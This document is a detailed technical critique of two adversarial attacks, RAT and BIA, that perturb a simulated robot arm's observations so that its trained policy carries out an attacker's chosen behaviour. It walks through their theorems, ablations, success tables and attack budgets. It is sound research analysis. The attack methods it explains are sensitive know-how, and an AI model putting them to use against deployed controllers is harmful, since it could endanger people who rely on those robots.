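Once the intention policy has caught up with its critic, states gain weight when their gradients align with the average gradient across the buffer. This fits poorly with Bai and colleagues' description of the weighting function as a way to identify crucial states. For example, the moment when the hand must grip the handle may be rare and require an unusual alteration. If its gradient conflicts with the rest, it loses weight even when the whole attack depends on it. In practice, the intention policy lags behind its critic and can only output Gaussian distributions, so the two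 losses will differ somewhat. It is unclear whether this difference is useful to the attacker.

The outer loss also repeats the critic's mistake at junction B of the delivery-robot example. The critic assumes that the intention policy will take the next turn, which is true at the switch in a mixed rollout but not in a real attack. The outer loss therefore doesn't train the weighting function to steer the adversary away from B.

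### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Bai and colleagues state two theorems about this procedure. The first assumes that the outer loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most K, and that the gradients of both losses never exceed ρ. For a training run of T updates, the inner step size is c₁/T, capped at 1, and the outer step size is c₂/√T, capped at 1/K. Under these conditions, the smallest expected squared gradient of the outer loss with respect to ω during the run is at most of order 1/√T. The second theorem is that, under the same conditions, the expected squared gradient of the inner loss tends to zero.

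Both theorems concern stationary points, where the gradient is zero and training stops making progress. A stationary point may be the best solution, a poor local one or a plateau. In the earlier example where the victim could not follow the intention policy, training could settle at the lowest divergence the budget allows, which would satisfy both theorems even though the attack failed. Bai and colleagues therefore overstate the second theorem when they say it ensures the adversary "can converge towards the optimal parameters".

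The step sizes raise a more basic problem. Proofs of this kind normally need step sizes whose sum is infinite, so that training can move as far as necessary, and whose squares have a finite sum, so that random errors die out. The proofs for RAT use both conditions. As printed, the theorem only requires each sum of outer step sizes to be "≤ ∞", which is true of any positive numbers. The stated rates have two possible readings, and neither satisfies both conditions at both levels.

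| Step sizes | Inner: sum | Inner: sum of squares | Outer: sum | Outer: sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant in a run of T updates: c₁/T and c₂/√T | c₁, however long the run | tends to 0 | grows without limit | c₂² |
| Shrinking at each update t: c₁/t and c₂/√t | grows without limit | finite | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The first, literal reading undermines the second theorem. If each inner step has size c₁/T and the size of the gradient never exceeds ρ, then T steps can move the adversary at most c₁ρ in total. Suppose c₁ = 5, the gradient has size 1, and the nearest stationary point is 10 units away. The adversary moves 5 units whether the run has 100 updates or 10,000, and the gradient at the end still has size 1.

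The first theorem still holds, but trivially, because the outer gradient contains the inner step size as a factor, as the formula for f(s) shows. In the worked example, f(A) was −1.3 with a step size of 0.1; with a step size of 0.0001 it would be about −0.0013. If the gradient of the weighting function is also bounded, which Shu and colleagues assume but the published theorem for RAT doesn't list, the squared outer gradient shrinks at least as fast as 1/T². This is faster than the rate in the theorem, and it would happen even if the program never updated the weights. The gradient is small because the trial steps are tiny, so its size is no evidence that the weights are good.

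Both theorems closely follow those of *Meta-Weight-Net*, which have the same rates and the same problem. Different step sizes might repair the proofs. But the theorems also treat the two losses as fixed functions. In RAT, the intention policy, the critic, the reward model and the stored states all change during training, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

### Removing one part at a time

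On four robot-arm tasks, Bai and colleagues tested each part's contribution by removing it. In the two drawer tasks, the attacker wanted the arm to take an object somewhere other than its usual target. In the two faucet tasks, the attacker wanted the arm to do the opposite of what it had learned. Each figure is the attack's average success rate over five runs.

| Task | Full RAT | No weighting function | No mixed rollouts | No intention policy |
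|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 99.1% | 91.3% | 68.0% | 21.7% |
| Drawer Close | 80.9% | 70.2% | 26.0% | 8.0% |
| Faucet Open | 84.4% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| Faucet Close | 95.1% | 94.1% | 59.1% | 13.0% |

Removing the intention policy makes the attack almost completely ineffective, with an average loss of 79 percentage points. Bai and colleagues say the policy matters largely because it reduces distribution drift. This experiment can't show that, because removing the policy also removes the target that the adversary imitates and the second half of every mixed rollout.

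The column without mixed rollouts is better evidence about drift, because the adversary still has a target to imitate there. Success fell on every task, by 27 to 55 points and by 37 on average, so the choice of stored states evidently matters a great deal. But the published paper doesn't specify which policy collected the data in this version. If the victim acted alone, the drop came from missing the wanted states, whereas if the intention policy acted alone, it came from missing the states that the victim reaches under attack.

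Without the weighting function, success fell by 7.8 points on Drawer Open, 10.7 on Drawer Close and 1.0 on Faucet Close, and rose by 5.4 on Faucet Open. The average drop across the four tasks was 3.5 points. The table doesn't include the spread between runs, but in the paper's main results RAT's success rate on Drawer Close had a standard deviation of 25 points. If the five runs here varied as much, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 16 points, which is larger than any of these changes. The full attack's success rate on Drawer Close was 76.0% in the main results and 80.9% in this table.

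Bai and colleagues also examined the weights directly. They took five perturbed policies from successive stages of training, recorded 100 episodes with each, and listed the weights that the function gave to the states in each episode. They then plotted these lists in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar lists close together. Episodes from different policies formed separate groups, which Bai and colleagues interpret as a sign that the function can distinguish good episodes from bad ones. But even an arbitrary function of the state could produce separate groups, because policies at different stages visit different states.

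In a second, more informative plot, more successful episodes appear to have received higher weights. That would emphasise the states of the wanted behaviour, which mixed rollouts already supply in large numbers. This overlap may explain why removing the weighting function weakens the attack so little. Removing both parts, or only mixed rollouts while keeping equal weights, would test this explanation. In the published results, the learned target and the mixed rollouts account for most of the attack's performance, and an attacker could probably leave out the weighting function with little loss.

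## Learning the attack from demonstrations without access to the victim's network

In the Behaviour Imitation Attack (BIA) of Yamabe and colleagues, the attacker supplies demonstrations, which are recordings of the wanted behaviour. The adversary then learns by trial and error to make the victim act as the recordings show. To make a window-opening arm close windows, the attacker would record a few runs of the same kind of arm closing a window. Unlike RAT, BIA does not use the victim's network for corrections or thousands of comparisons to define the attack's goal.

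### Turning recordings into a reward

Learning from recordings is called imitation learning. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to output the recorded action in each recorded state. BIA can't use it directly because its adversary outputs altered observations, and the recordings show only what the arm should do, not which observations would make the victim do it. To correct the adversary using an error in the victim's action, the attacker would need to know how that action changes with the observation. This is the derivative that RAT computes from the victim's network.

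Adversarial imitation learning gets round this by turning the recordings into a reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), train a policy together with a second network, the discriminator, which takes a state and an action and outputs a number d(s, a) between 0 and 1. Training pushes this number towards 1 for the policy's behaviour and towards 0 for recorded behaviour. The policy receives a reward of −log d(s, a) at each step, which is higher when its behaviour resembles the recordings. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to attacks. In BIA, the victim produces the behaviour and the adversary receives the reward.

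The discriminator's training maximises

E_{π∘ν}[log d(s, a)] + E_{π_target}[log(1 − d(s, a))]

where each E is the expected discounted total over an episode. In practice, the program estimates the second term from the recordings.

For any one state and action, the produced examples pull the discriminator's output up with a strength of 1 − d each, and the recorded ones pull it down with a strength of d each. If ρ_ν and ρ_target are the frequencies of that state and action under attack and in the target behaviour, the pulls balance when ρ_ν(1 − d) = ρ_target d. The best discriminator is therefore

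d* = ρ_ν / (ρ_ν + ρ_target)

It outputs 0.5 where the two frequencies agree, more where the victim does something too often, and less where the victim does it too rarely.

### Matching occupancy instead of single actions

The frequencies in this formula are occupancy measures. Putting d* back into the objective gives, apart from a scale factor and a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

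JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Here D is the KL divergence. JS is zero when P and Q are equal and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, even if they do not overlap. GAIL also gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly, as described in *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation with several agents.

If the victim can follow the target policy exactly, matching the occupancy measure and matching every action are equivalent, at least in the states that the target policy visits. They differ when an exact match is impossible, which is common under a small attack budget. In the earlier delivery robot example, the target policy turns left at A and again at B to reach the attacker's dock, but no permitted reading makes the robot turn left at B. Suppose the robot stays where it arrives, the recordings continue after arrival, and γ = 0.9, so that the weights add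 up to 10.

| | First junction (weight 1) | Second junction (weight 0.9) | Final place (weight 8.1) | Weight shared with recordings | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | A, left | B, left | attacker's dock | 10 | 0 |
| Attack through B | A, left | B, right | owner's depot | 1 | 0.62 |
| Attack through C | A, right | C, left | attacker's dock | 8.1 | 0.13 |

Occupancy matching strongly favours the route through C because the robot then spends most of its time in places where the recordings show it. A step-by-step attack takes the route through B instead.

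The advantage depends on what the attacker records. If the recordings stop just before arrival, only the junctions count, so the route through B shares a weight of 1 out of 1.9 with the recordings and the route through C shares none.

Ho and Ermon's theory assumes that the learner can adopt any policy, whereas an adversary can produce only some policies. Yamabe and colleagues offer a proof in an appendix that the theory still applies. Their proof requires the set of achievable occupancy measures to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable measures is also achievable. To show this, they mix two adversaries in the same proportion in every state, but the resulting policy's occupancy measure is generally not the same mixture of the two original measures. This gap is easy to fix by letting the proportion vary from state to state.

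### Theorem 5.1

Theorem 5.1 of Yamabe and colleagues' paper connects imitation learning to the adversary's decision process. It covers any divergence that one can write as a maximum over discriminators:

D(π∘ν, π_target) = max_d { E_{π∘ν}[g(d(s, a, s′))] − E_{π_target}[f(d(s, a, s′))] }

where g is concave and f is convex. For GAIL, g(d) = log d and f(d) = −log(1 − d). Let d* be the discriminator that attains the maximum. For altered states within the budget, the adversary's reward is

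R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = −[Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) g(d*(s, a, s′))] / [Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)]

and any other altered state earns a large penalty. The transitions are those of the earlier reduction to reinforcement learning. The theorem then states that

argmin_ν D(π∘ν, π_target) = argmax_ν E_ν[R̂(s, ŝ, s′)]

The adversary that brings the victim closest to the target policy earns the most reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for this adversary without access to the victim's parameters.

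The proof begins by fixing the discriminator at d*. The term with f then depends only on the target policy, so the adversary can't change it. The adversary therefore has to minimise the expected total of g(d*), which is the same as maximising the expected total of an ordinary reward, −g(d*). The rest of the proof adapts the 2020 argument of Zhang and colleagues, replacing the victim's negated reward with the attacker's reward. The program never has to compute the fraction in R̂, because the rewards of the actions the victim takes average to the same value.

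### One pass of the algorithm

In each pass, the victim first acts under attack. The program stores each step and updates the discriminator on the stored and recorded state-action pairs. The discriminator receives the true state because the attacker cares about what the arm does in its actual situation. The program then calculates −log d for each stored step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the adversary, treating ŝ as the adversary's action.

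With the two altered states from the first section, the arm closes the window with probability 0.8 when shown ŝ₁ and 0.4 when shown ŝ₂. Suppose the recorded arm closes it on 60% of its visits to this state, and the adversary currently always shows ŝ₂. Suppose also that the state comes up equally often in both sets of data and that later steps don't matter.

| | Close | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the recordings | 0.6 | 0.4 |
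| Share under attack | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Best discriminator output, d* | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Adversary's reward, −log d* | 0.92 | 0.51 |

Showing ŝ₂ earns 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.67 on average, and showing ŝ₁ earns 0.84. The update therefore makes the adversary show ŝ₁ more often, which is right, because the arm isn't yet closing the window often enough.

Yamabe and colleagues' objective adds the two logarithmic terms, as above, but their pseudocode has a minus between them. This is evidently a misprint, because the minus would push the discriminator's output in the same direction for produced and recorded behaviour, and the discriminator would no longer separate them. For a closely related method, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, use the plus and treat log d as a cost, which is the same as treating −log d as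 a reward. If the discriminator is instead trained to output 1 for recordings, as is also common, the reward must change too. Otherwise, in the example, the outputs would become 0.6 for closing and 0.4 for opening, and the unchanged reward −log d would encourage the adversary to keep the window open.

The size of the updates also matters. If the adversary switches entirely to ŝ₁ before the discriminator changes, the arm closes the window 80% of the time, which is too often. The next discriminator outputs 0.57 for closing and 0.33 for opening, which makes ŝ₂ the better choice again. The adversary could keep switching between the two instead of showing each half the time, which is the correct solution. Yamabe and colleagues report that attack performance drops significantly when the two networks' training gets out of balance.

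The same example shows a flaw in the theorem as printed. At the half-and-half mixture, d* is 0.5 for both actions, so every altered state gets a reward of 0.69. An adversary that always shows ŝ₁ would get the same reward under this discriminator, although it doesn't match the recordings. The best adversary does maximise the reward, but so do others that are worse. The error arises because the proof treats d* as fixed, when it depends on the adversary. The flaw does little harm in practice because the algorithm keeps retraining the discriminator as the adversary changes.

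### Leaving out the victim's actions

The version of BIA described so far is black-box because its discriminator takes the victim's actions as input. In the no-box version, the discriminator d(s, s′) takes two successive states instead, and the adversary's reward is −log d(s, s′). The recordings then don't need to include actions either. This could help an attacker who has only tracked an arm's movements, provided the tracking supplies the same readings that the victim receives.

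Yamabe and colleagues found that the no-box version worked nearly as well on their simulated arm, and they attribute this to its deterministic transitions, in which each action in a given state has only one possible result. A theorem by Yang and colleagues makes the reason more precise. With KL divergences, and with the same environment for both policies,

D(ρ_ν(s, a) ‖ ρ_target(s, a)) − D(ρ_ν(s, s′) ‖ ρ_target(s, s′)) = D(ρ_ν(a | s, s′) ‖ ρ_target(a | s, s′))

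The left side is what the attacker loses by comparing successive states instead of actions. On the right, ρ(a | s, s′) is the probability that action a caused the transition from s to s′. If only one action can cause that transition, both policies must have taken it, so the right side is zero and the attacker loses nothing.

Determinism alone does not guarantee this, because two actions may have the same result. Randomness can also hide the difference between actions that have different effects. Suppose the recorded arm pushes the window in 90% of steps and the victim under attack pushes it in 10%.

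| | Chance that the window moves after a push | Chance that it moves without a push | Divergence using actions | Divergence using successive states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic window | 100% | 0% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Very unreliable window | 60% | 50% | 1.76 | 0.013 |

With the unreliable window, successive states contain less than 1% of the difference, so a discriminator would need very many recordings to detect it. The windows would still end up in different places. Over 100 steps, the window moves an average of 59 times in the recordings and 51 times under attack.

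Researchers disagree about how often the loss matters on robots. Yang and colleagues expect it in most real tasks, citing a robotic hand, where countless combinations of joint forces produce the same change of pose. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, argue that it almost vanishes. In the standard equations of motion, a robot's position, velocity and acceleration determine the forces on its joints, so a change of state reveals the action. They extend the argument to small random disturbances. On five of the six simulated robots they tested, imitation from states alone scored slightly higher than imitation with actions, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

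Both views can be correct for different machines. The proof by Cheng and colleagues treats the action as the net force on each joint, so it does not apply to a hand in which several motors share a joint. It also has little bearing on contact. An arm pressing on a closed window does not move it, whether it presses gently or hard, so recordings of positions would not help a no-box attacker who wanted the arm to press hard enough to break the frame.

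The two versions of BIA had similar results, but these don't isolate the effect of hiding the actions, because Yamabe and colleagues trained the versions with different variants of GAIL (DAC and OPOLO). They also tested the no-box version only on the deterministic arm.

### How many recordings, and how good

In the main experiments, the attacker had 20 recorded episodes. Yamabe and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with 1, 4, 8, 12 and 16 episodes, using an attack budget of 0.3 against undefended victims. The attack performed about equally well with four or more episodes, but worse with only one. They suggest that the objects' starting positions vary too much for one recording to cover, and they expect environments with more randomness to need more recordings.

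Only two of the four tasks, closing the window and closing the drawer, provide much evidence about the effect of using fewer recordings. When the attacker wanted the arm to open a window or a drawer, the attack achieved little even with 20 recordings, so using fewer could not make it much worse. Four recordings are very few compared with the thousands of comparisons that RAT needs, although a recorded episode contains far more information than a single comparison.

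A second experiment varied the quality of the recordings. For each of the attacker's tasks, Yamabe and colleagues used three target policies that differed in how well they performed it. The table shows the average reward on that task for both the target policy acting alone and the victim under attack.

| Attacker's task | Weak target → attack | Medium target → attack | Strong target → attack |
|---|---|---|---|
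| Close window | 803 → 777 | 3,389 → 3,298 | 4,543 → 3,962 |
| Open window | 461 → 358 | 2,076 → 585 | 4,508 → 566 |
| Close drawer | 1,029 → 1,470 | 3,480 → 4,252 | 4,868 → 4,760 |
| Open drawer | 1,175 → 1,278 | 2,544 → 1,169 | 4,713 → 1,556 |

Yamabe and colleagues conclude that weaker target policies lead to weaker attacks. GAIL copies the recorded behaviour, including its faults, a known weakness that *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) also describes. The results on the two closing tasks support the conclusion. On the opening tasks, however, replacing the medium target with the strong one roughly doubled the quality of the recordings, but the window attack did not improve and the drawer attack improved by less than the spread between episodes.

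One possible reason is that the victim never came close to the recorded behaviour. A good discriminator then outputs almost 1 for everything the victim does. An improvement that lowers the output from 0.99 to 0.98 raises the reward only from 0.01 to 0.02, which gives the adversary little to learn from. Recordings that the victim can nearly reproduce might then be more useful than perfect ones. Yamabe and colleagues suggest something similar, but they did not choose their target policies by how closely each resembled the victim's behaviour.

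With the medium target for closing the drawer, the victim did better than the policy it was supposed to copy. The standard deviation of the target's reward was 1,744, compared with 9 for the victim's. The attack therefore did not reproduce the target's failures, and a high reward on the attacker's task does not prove close imitation.

### What the attacker still needs

Even in the no-box version, the attacker must be able to run the victim in its environment, because the adversary learns from what happens after each altered observation. For example, someone who bought the same model of robot could train the adversary on their own unit without inspecting its software. The attack on safe controllers by Fan and colleagues avoids these trial runs by building a stand-in for the victim, but it requires recordings of a safe controller doing the victim's task.

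Training took about six hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, compared with 4.3 hours for SA-RL. The attacker must also find settings that keep the adversary and the discriminator in balance. Yamabe and colleagues considered five learning rates for the adversary and six for the discriminator, and training all 30 combinations to completion would take about 186 hours. They used the reward on the attacker's task to select the best adversaries, though not to train them. An attacker without that reward could choose by watching the results.

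During the attack, the attacker must read every true state and replace it before the victim acts. The budget of 0.3 let the attacker change each of the arm's 39 readings by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The trained adversary needs only one pass through its network per step, whereas targeted PGD took 37 seconds per episode. With image input, the adversary's output is much larger, and BIA was far less effective.

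Finally, someone or something has to perform the behaviour for the demonstrations. Yamabe and colleagues say that an attacker can easily prepare them by carrying out the behaviour several times. In their experiments, however, the demonstrations came from a policy fully trained with the reward for the attacker's task. A person steering the arm by hand would probably produce slower and less consistent recordings, and the experiments don't show how well BIA would learn from them. For a behaviour that is hard to perform, such as the simulated robot's dance on one leg, comparisons like those in RAT would be easier to supply than demonstrations.

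## Results on simulated robots

Bai et al. and Yamabe et al. both ran their main experiments in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. At each step, the arm's policy receives 39 readings and outputs four numbers that determine the next movement. Each task is to move one object, such as a drawer or a faucet, to a set position. Many tasks come in pairs, such as opening and closing a window, so an attacker can try to make an arm trained on one do the other.

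Each task has its own reward, and the two rewards in a pair are not opposites. An arm that never touches the window does badly at both opening and closing it, so an attacker can't get the window shut just by minimising the reward for opening it.

In Meta-World, a task is complete when the object is within a set distance of its goal. That distance is 2 cm for locking or unlocking the door, 3 cm for opening the drawer, 5 cm for the window, 5.5 cm for closing the drawer and 7 cm for the faucet. Bai and colleagues report the share of episodes that succeed. Yamabe and colleagues mainly report the total reward on the attacker's task, and an arm can earn part of that reward without completing the task.

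### RAT's 16 comparisons

Bai and colleagues attacked simulated robot arms, each trained on a single skill for one million steps with soft actor-critic. In the "manipulation" tests, the attacker tried to make the arm move the object to a place away from its usual target, and the attack succeeded if the object ended up within 5 cm of that place. In the "opposite" tests, the attacker tried to make the arm do the reverse of its trained skill, and Bai and colleagues used Meta-World's own rules to judge success. The attack budget was 0.1.

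Bai and colleagues compared RAT mainly with SA-RL and PA-AD, which normally minimise the victim's reward. They trained one version of each with a reward learned from as many preference labels as RAT received, and another, the "oracle" version, with a true reward. The tables give success rates in per cent, with standard deviations for the two strongest attacks.

| Manipulation | RAT | SA-RL, true reward | SA-RL, learned reward | PA-AD, true reward |
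|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 87.0 ± 10.0 | 76.5 ± 15.0 | 39.5 | 4.5 |
| Door Unlock | 97.0 ± 6.6 | 11.1 ± 13.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Window Open | 72.5 ± 19.6 | 30.0 ± 21.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Window Close | 72.5 ± 40.0 | 99.0 ± 3.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| Drawer Open | 97.5 ± 4.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Drawer Close | 76.0 ± 25.0 | 57.5 ± 18.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Faucet Open | 84.0 ± 21.2 | 63.5 ± 20.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
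| Faucet Close | 91.0 ± 6.7 | 66.5 ± 16.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | 84.7 | 63.0 | 13.3 | 0.8 |

| Opposite | RAT | SA-RL, true reward | SA-RL, learned reward | PA-AD, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 99.0 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 13.4 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| Door Unlock | 98.5 ± 4.0 | 8.0 ± 18.3 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Window Open | 77.5 ± 33.4 | 15.0 ± 16.6 | 7.0 | 15.5 |
| Window Close | 99.0 ± 0.0 | 63.0 ± 34.7 | 20.0 | 38.5 |
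| Drawer Open | 85.5 ± 29.3 | 1.1 ± 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Drawer Close | 92.0 ± 17.3 | 81.0 ± 20.9 | 63.0 | 88.5 |
| Faucet Open | 81.5 ± 29.7 | 6.0 ± 18.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Faucet Close | 96.0 ± 12.8 | 7.0 ± 12.8 | 8.0 | 19.0 |
| Average | 91.1 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 22.8 |

RAT had the highest success rate in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The exceptions were Window Close and Drawer Open in the manipulation tests, where SA-RL with the true reward did better. One very bad result, on Door Unlock, lowered SA-RL's average in those tests. Without that task, RAT's lead shrinks from 22 points to about 12. Random noise never succeeded in the manipulation tests and averaged 1% in the opposite ones, so RAT's results aren't a side effect of disturbing the arm.

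Bai and colleagues suggest that SA-RL and PA-AD explore too little because they can act only through the fixed victim. But both methods act through the same victim, so this doesn't explain why SA-RL moved the drawer to the chosen place every time with the true reward while PA-AD never did.

The standard deviations are large. On Window Close in the manipulation tests, RAT averaged 72.5% success with a standard deviation of 40 points. The highest possible standard deviation for that average is about 45, which occurs when every training run either always succeeds or always fails, so some runs must have produced a nearly perfect adversary and others an almost useless one. This variation matters more to a researcher comparing averages than to an attacker, who can train several adversaries and keep the best.

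Some of the printed figures are also hard to reconcile. The results are described as averages over 30 episodes, but 72.5% of 30 would be 21.75 successes, which is impossible. Nearly all the averages would fit ten runs of 20 episodes each. One baseline has an average of 0.5% and a standard deviation of zero, which would require every run to have a success rate of exactly 0.5%. These problems are too small to erase the largest gaps, such as 97% against 11%, but they may affect the smaller ones.

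### Which reward the "oracle" attacks used

According to the main text of the *RAT* paper, the oracle versions use the true reward of the attacker's task, but according to the appendix, they use the victim's reward. If the main text is right, SA-RL had better information than RAT about the attacker's goal and still usually did worse, which is strong evidence for RAT. If the appendix is right, SA-RL was trained only to make the victim fail, so its low success rates would be unsurprising.

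The manipulation results fit the main text. SA-RL brought the drawer to within 5 cm of a particular place in every episode, which an adversary would not learn to do if it were trained only to minimise the victim's reward. The appendix sentence also swaps the inventors of SA-RL and PA-AD, so it may simply have been written carelessly.

The results are less clear on the opposite tests, where PA-AD averaged 22.8% with the true reward and 25.9% with a learned one. The true reward should do at least as well, because it specifies the attacker's task exactly. But the gap is small, and PA-AD may be too erratic on these tasks for the difference to be meaningful.

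### BIA's ten tasks

Yamabe and colleagues trained their victims with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The attacks could change each reading by up to 0.3 standard deviations. BIA learned from 20 recorded episodes, while SA-RL and PA-AD maximised the attacker's true reward. Targeted PGD had access to both the victim's network and the target policy, which produced the recordings. The table gives the average reward on the attacker's task over 50 episodes. Its figure for the target policy comes from running that policy directly, without a victim.

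| Attacker's task | Target policy | BIA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Targeted PGD | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 3,962 | 4,505 | 4,255 | 1,666 | 947 |
| Open window | 4,508 | 566 | 506 | 493 | 515 | 322 |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 4,760 | 4,658 | 3,768 | 2,891 | 1,069 |
| Open drawer | 4,713 | 1,556 | 1,499 | 1,607 | 953 | 841 |
| Close faucet | 4,754 | 3,316 | 3,409 | 1,241 | 1,092 | 897 |
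| Open faucet | 4,544 | 3,031 | 1,448 | 1,420 | 2,541 | 1,372 |
| Press handle | 4,546 | 4,631 | 4,625 | 4,726 | 1,994 | 1,865 |
| Pull handle | 4,442 | 4,268 | 3,617 | 2,065 | 2,198 | 1,426 |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 2,043 | 1,937 | 763 | 640 | 589 |
| Unlock door | 4,690 | 3,336 | 3,421 | 3,295 | 531 | 391 |

BIA did better than targeted PGD on every task and about as well as SA-RL on most. On closing the window, it scored 3,962, compared with 4,543 for the target policy and 947 for random noise. On opening the window, no attack scored above 566. The no-box version of BIA came within 11% of the black-box version on every task.

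Averaging the published success rates over the ten tasks gives 57.8% for both BIA and SA-RL, 39.2% for PA-AD, 11.0% for targeted PGD and 2.4% for random noise. Matching SA-RL is a good result for BIA because an attacker is more likely to have the few recordings BIA uses than the carefully designed reward function SA-RL uses.

Yamabe and colleagues say that success rates follow the same trend as rewards, which is broadly true except on the faucet-opening task. There, BIA earned two-thirds of the target policy's reward but succeeded in only 12% of episodes, and targeted PGD earned more than half of that reward without a single success. Partial progress evidently earns a lot of reward on this task, so judging by reward alone would overestimate how often the attacks succeeded.

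### Why opening was so much harder than closing

Yamabe and colleagues single out opening the window, opening the drawer and locking the door as tasks on which every attack was weak. They argue that the victim's usual states and actions differ more from the target policy's on these tasks, which makes an attack extremely difficult.

The paper doesn't report a measurement of this gap, and the difference between the skills can't fully explain the results. The same two skills are involved when an opener has to close a window and when a closer has to open one, but BIA succeeded in 72% of episodes in one direction and 12% in the other. The gap may well differ between these two tasks, since the window starts in a different position, but the tasks also differ in other ways. Random noise closed the drawer in 22% of episodes and never opened it, and the permitted distance is almost twice as large for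 closing.

RAT's results provide another check. The next table compares the success rates, in per cent, on the eight tasks that both groups used. The task names in RAT's opposite tests are assumed to name the attacker's tasks, as in the work on BIA.

| Attacker's task | SA-RL (Yamabe and colleagues) | BIA | SA-RL, true reward (Bai and colleagues) | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open window | 6 | 12 | 15 | 77.5 |
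| Close window | 100 | 72 | 63 | 99 |
| Open drawer | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 85.5 |
| Close drawer | 100 | 100 | 81 | 92 |
| Open faucet | 0 | 12 | 6 | 81.5 |
| Close faucet | 68 | 68 | 7 | 96 |
| Lock door | 46 | 50 | 8 | 99 |
| Unlock door | 68 | 64 | 8 | 98.5 |

Bai and colleagues don't specify whether a name such as Drawer Open refers to the attacker's task or the victim's original skill. In Yamabe and colleagues' tests, closing the drawer was much easier for SA-RL than opening it, and Bai and colleagues' figures show the same pattern if the names refer to the attacker's tasks. If the names refer to the victims' skills, the values in the last two columns should be swapped within each pair of rows. RAT's rates would then be 99% for opening the window and 92% for opening the drawer, so its results on these tasks are high either way.

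RAT succeeded at opening the window and the drawer, so a large gap in behaviour doesn't make an attack nearly impossible in general. These behaviours may still be out of reach for particular victims. Targeted PGD made no progress at opening the drawer even when Yamabe and colleagues raised its budget to 10 standard deviations, so their victim's network may hardly ever produce the necessary pull.

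Results for SA-RL, which both groups tested, are evidence that RAT did not simply face easier victims. SA-RL opened the window, drawer and faucet in at most 15% of episodes in either set of experiments, and on the faucet and door tasks where it did well for Yamabe and colleagues, it did far worse for Bai and colleagues. This comparison assumes that the task names have the same meaning in both sets of experiments, that the oracle version had the attacker's reward, and that both groups tuned SA-RL equally well. Yamabe and colleagues searched over 16 combinations of learning rates, while Bai and colleagues say that they kept the settings from the earlier work.

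If the victims were not easier to attack, the most likely cause of the difference is how the attacks learn. BIA and SA-RL have to find useful alterations by trial and error, and they learn very little when the arm never opens the drawer. RAT gets a correction from the victim's network in every stored state, and its intention policy supplies states in which the drawer is already opening. Access to the network is not enough by itself, since targeted PGD also had it and made the arm open the window in only 8% of episodes.

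### Why the two attacks cannot be ranked

Nobody has published a test of RAT and BIA on the same victims, and Yamabe and colleagues didn't include RAT among their baselines. The table therefore doesn't show that RAT is about twice as effective as BIA, whose average over the eight tasks is 47%.

| | RAT | BIA |
|---|---|---|
| Victims trained with | soft actor-critic | PPO |
| Attack budget | 0.1, unit not stated | 0.3 standard deviations |
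| Access to the victim | its full network | its inputs, with or without its actions |
| Description of the target | 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons | 20 recorded episodes |
| Main measure | success rate | reward on the attacker's task |

The victim's training algorithm may have a large effect on how well an attack works. Soft actor-critic encourages varied actions during training, so its victims may have learned responses to a wider range of situations, which would give an attacker more behaviours to exploit. PPO victims might be less flexible. Neither group tested its attack on both kinds of victim, which would have been a fairly easy way to check.

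RAT should be expected to do better than BIA because it uses information that BIA's attacker doesn't have. A fair test would give both attacks the same victims and budget, and report how much the extra information helps.

### What the attack budget means in centimetres

Both groups describe their alterations as small, but how much a budget allows the adversary to change a reading depends on the budget's units. Yamabe and colleagues standardise each reading by how much it varied while the victim was training. If the drawer handle's reading had a standard deviation of 10 cm (an invented figure), a budget of 0.3 would allow the adversary to shift the handle's reported position by up to 3 cm. The same budget would allow almost no change to a reading that hardly varied during training.

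Bai and colleagues give a budget of 0.1 without mentioning any rescaling. If they standardised in the same way, the handle could appear 1 cm from where it is. If they used the simulator's own units, which measure distance in metres, it could appear 10 cm away, twice the distance that counts as success in the manipulation tests. An adversary might then accomplish some of these tasks by shifting the apparent position of the target and letting the arm operate normally. Bai and colleagues call the alterations "imperceptible", but a 10 cm error would be too large to fit that description on a robot that has to hit a drawer handle.

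The budget also applies separately at each step, so in the invented example with a 3 cm limit, the handle could appear 3 cm too far left at one step and 3 cm too far right at the next. A real handle doesn't jump 6 cm in a fraction of a second, but the simulated victims have no way to reject such observations.

Bai and colleagues found that success rose with the budget for all the attacks they compared, over budgets from 0.05 to 0.15 on Drawer Open in the manipulation tests and from 0.02 to 0.1 on Faucet Close in the opposite tests. Yamabe and colleagues varied BIA's budget from 0.05 to 0.5 on the window and drawer tasks. At the upper end, the arm closed the window and the drawer almost as well as the target policy.

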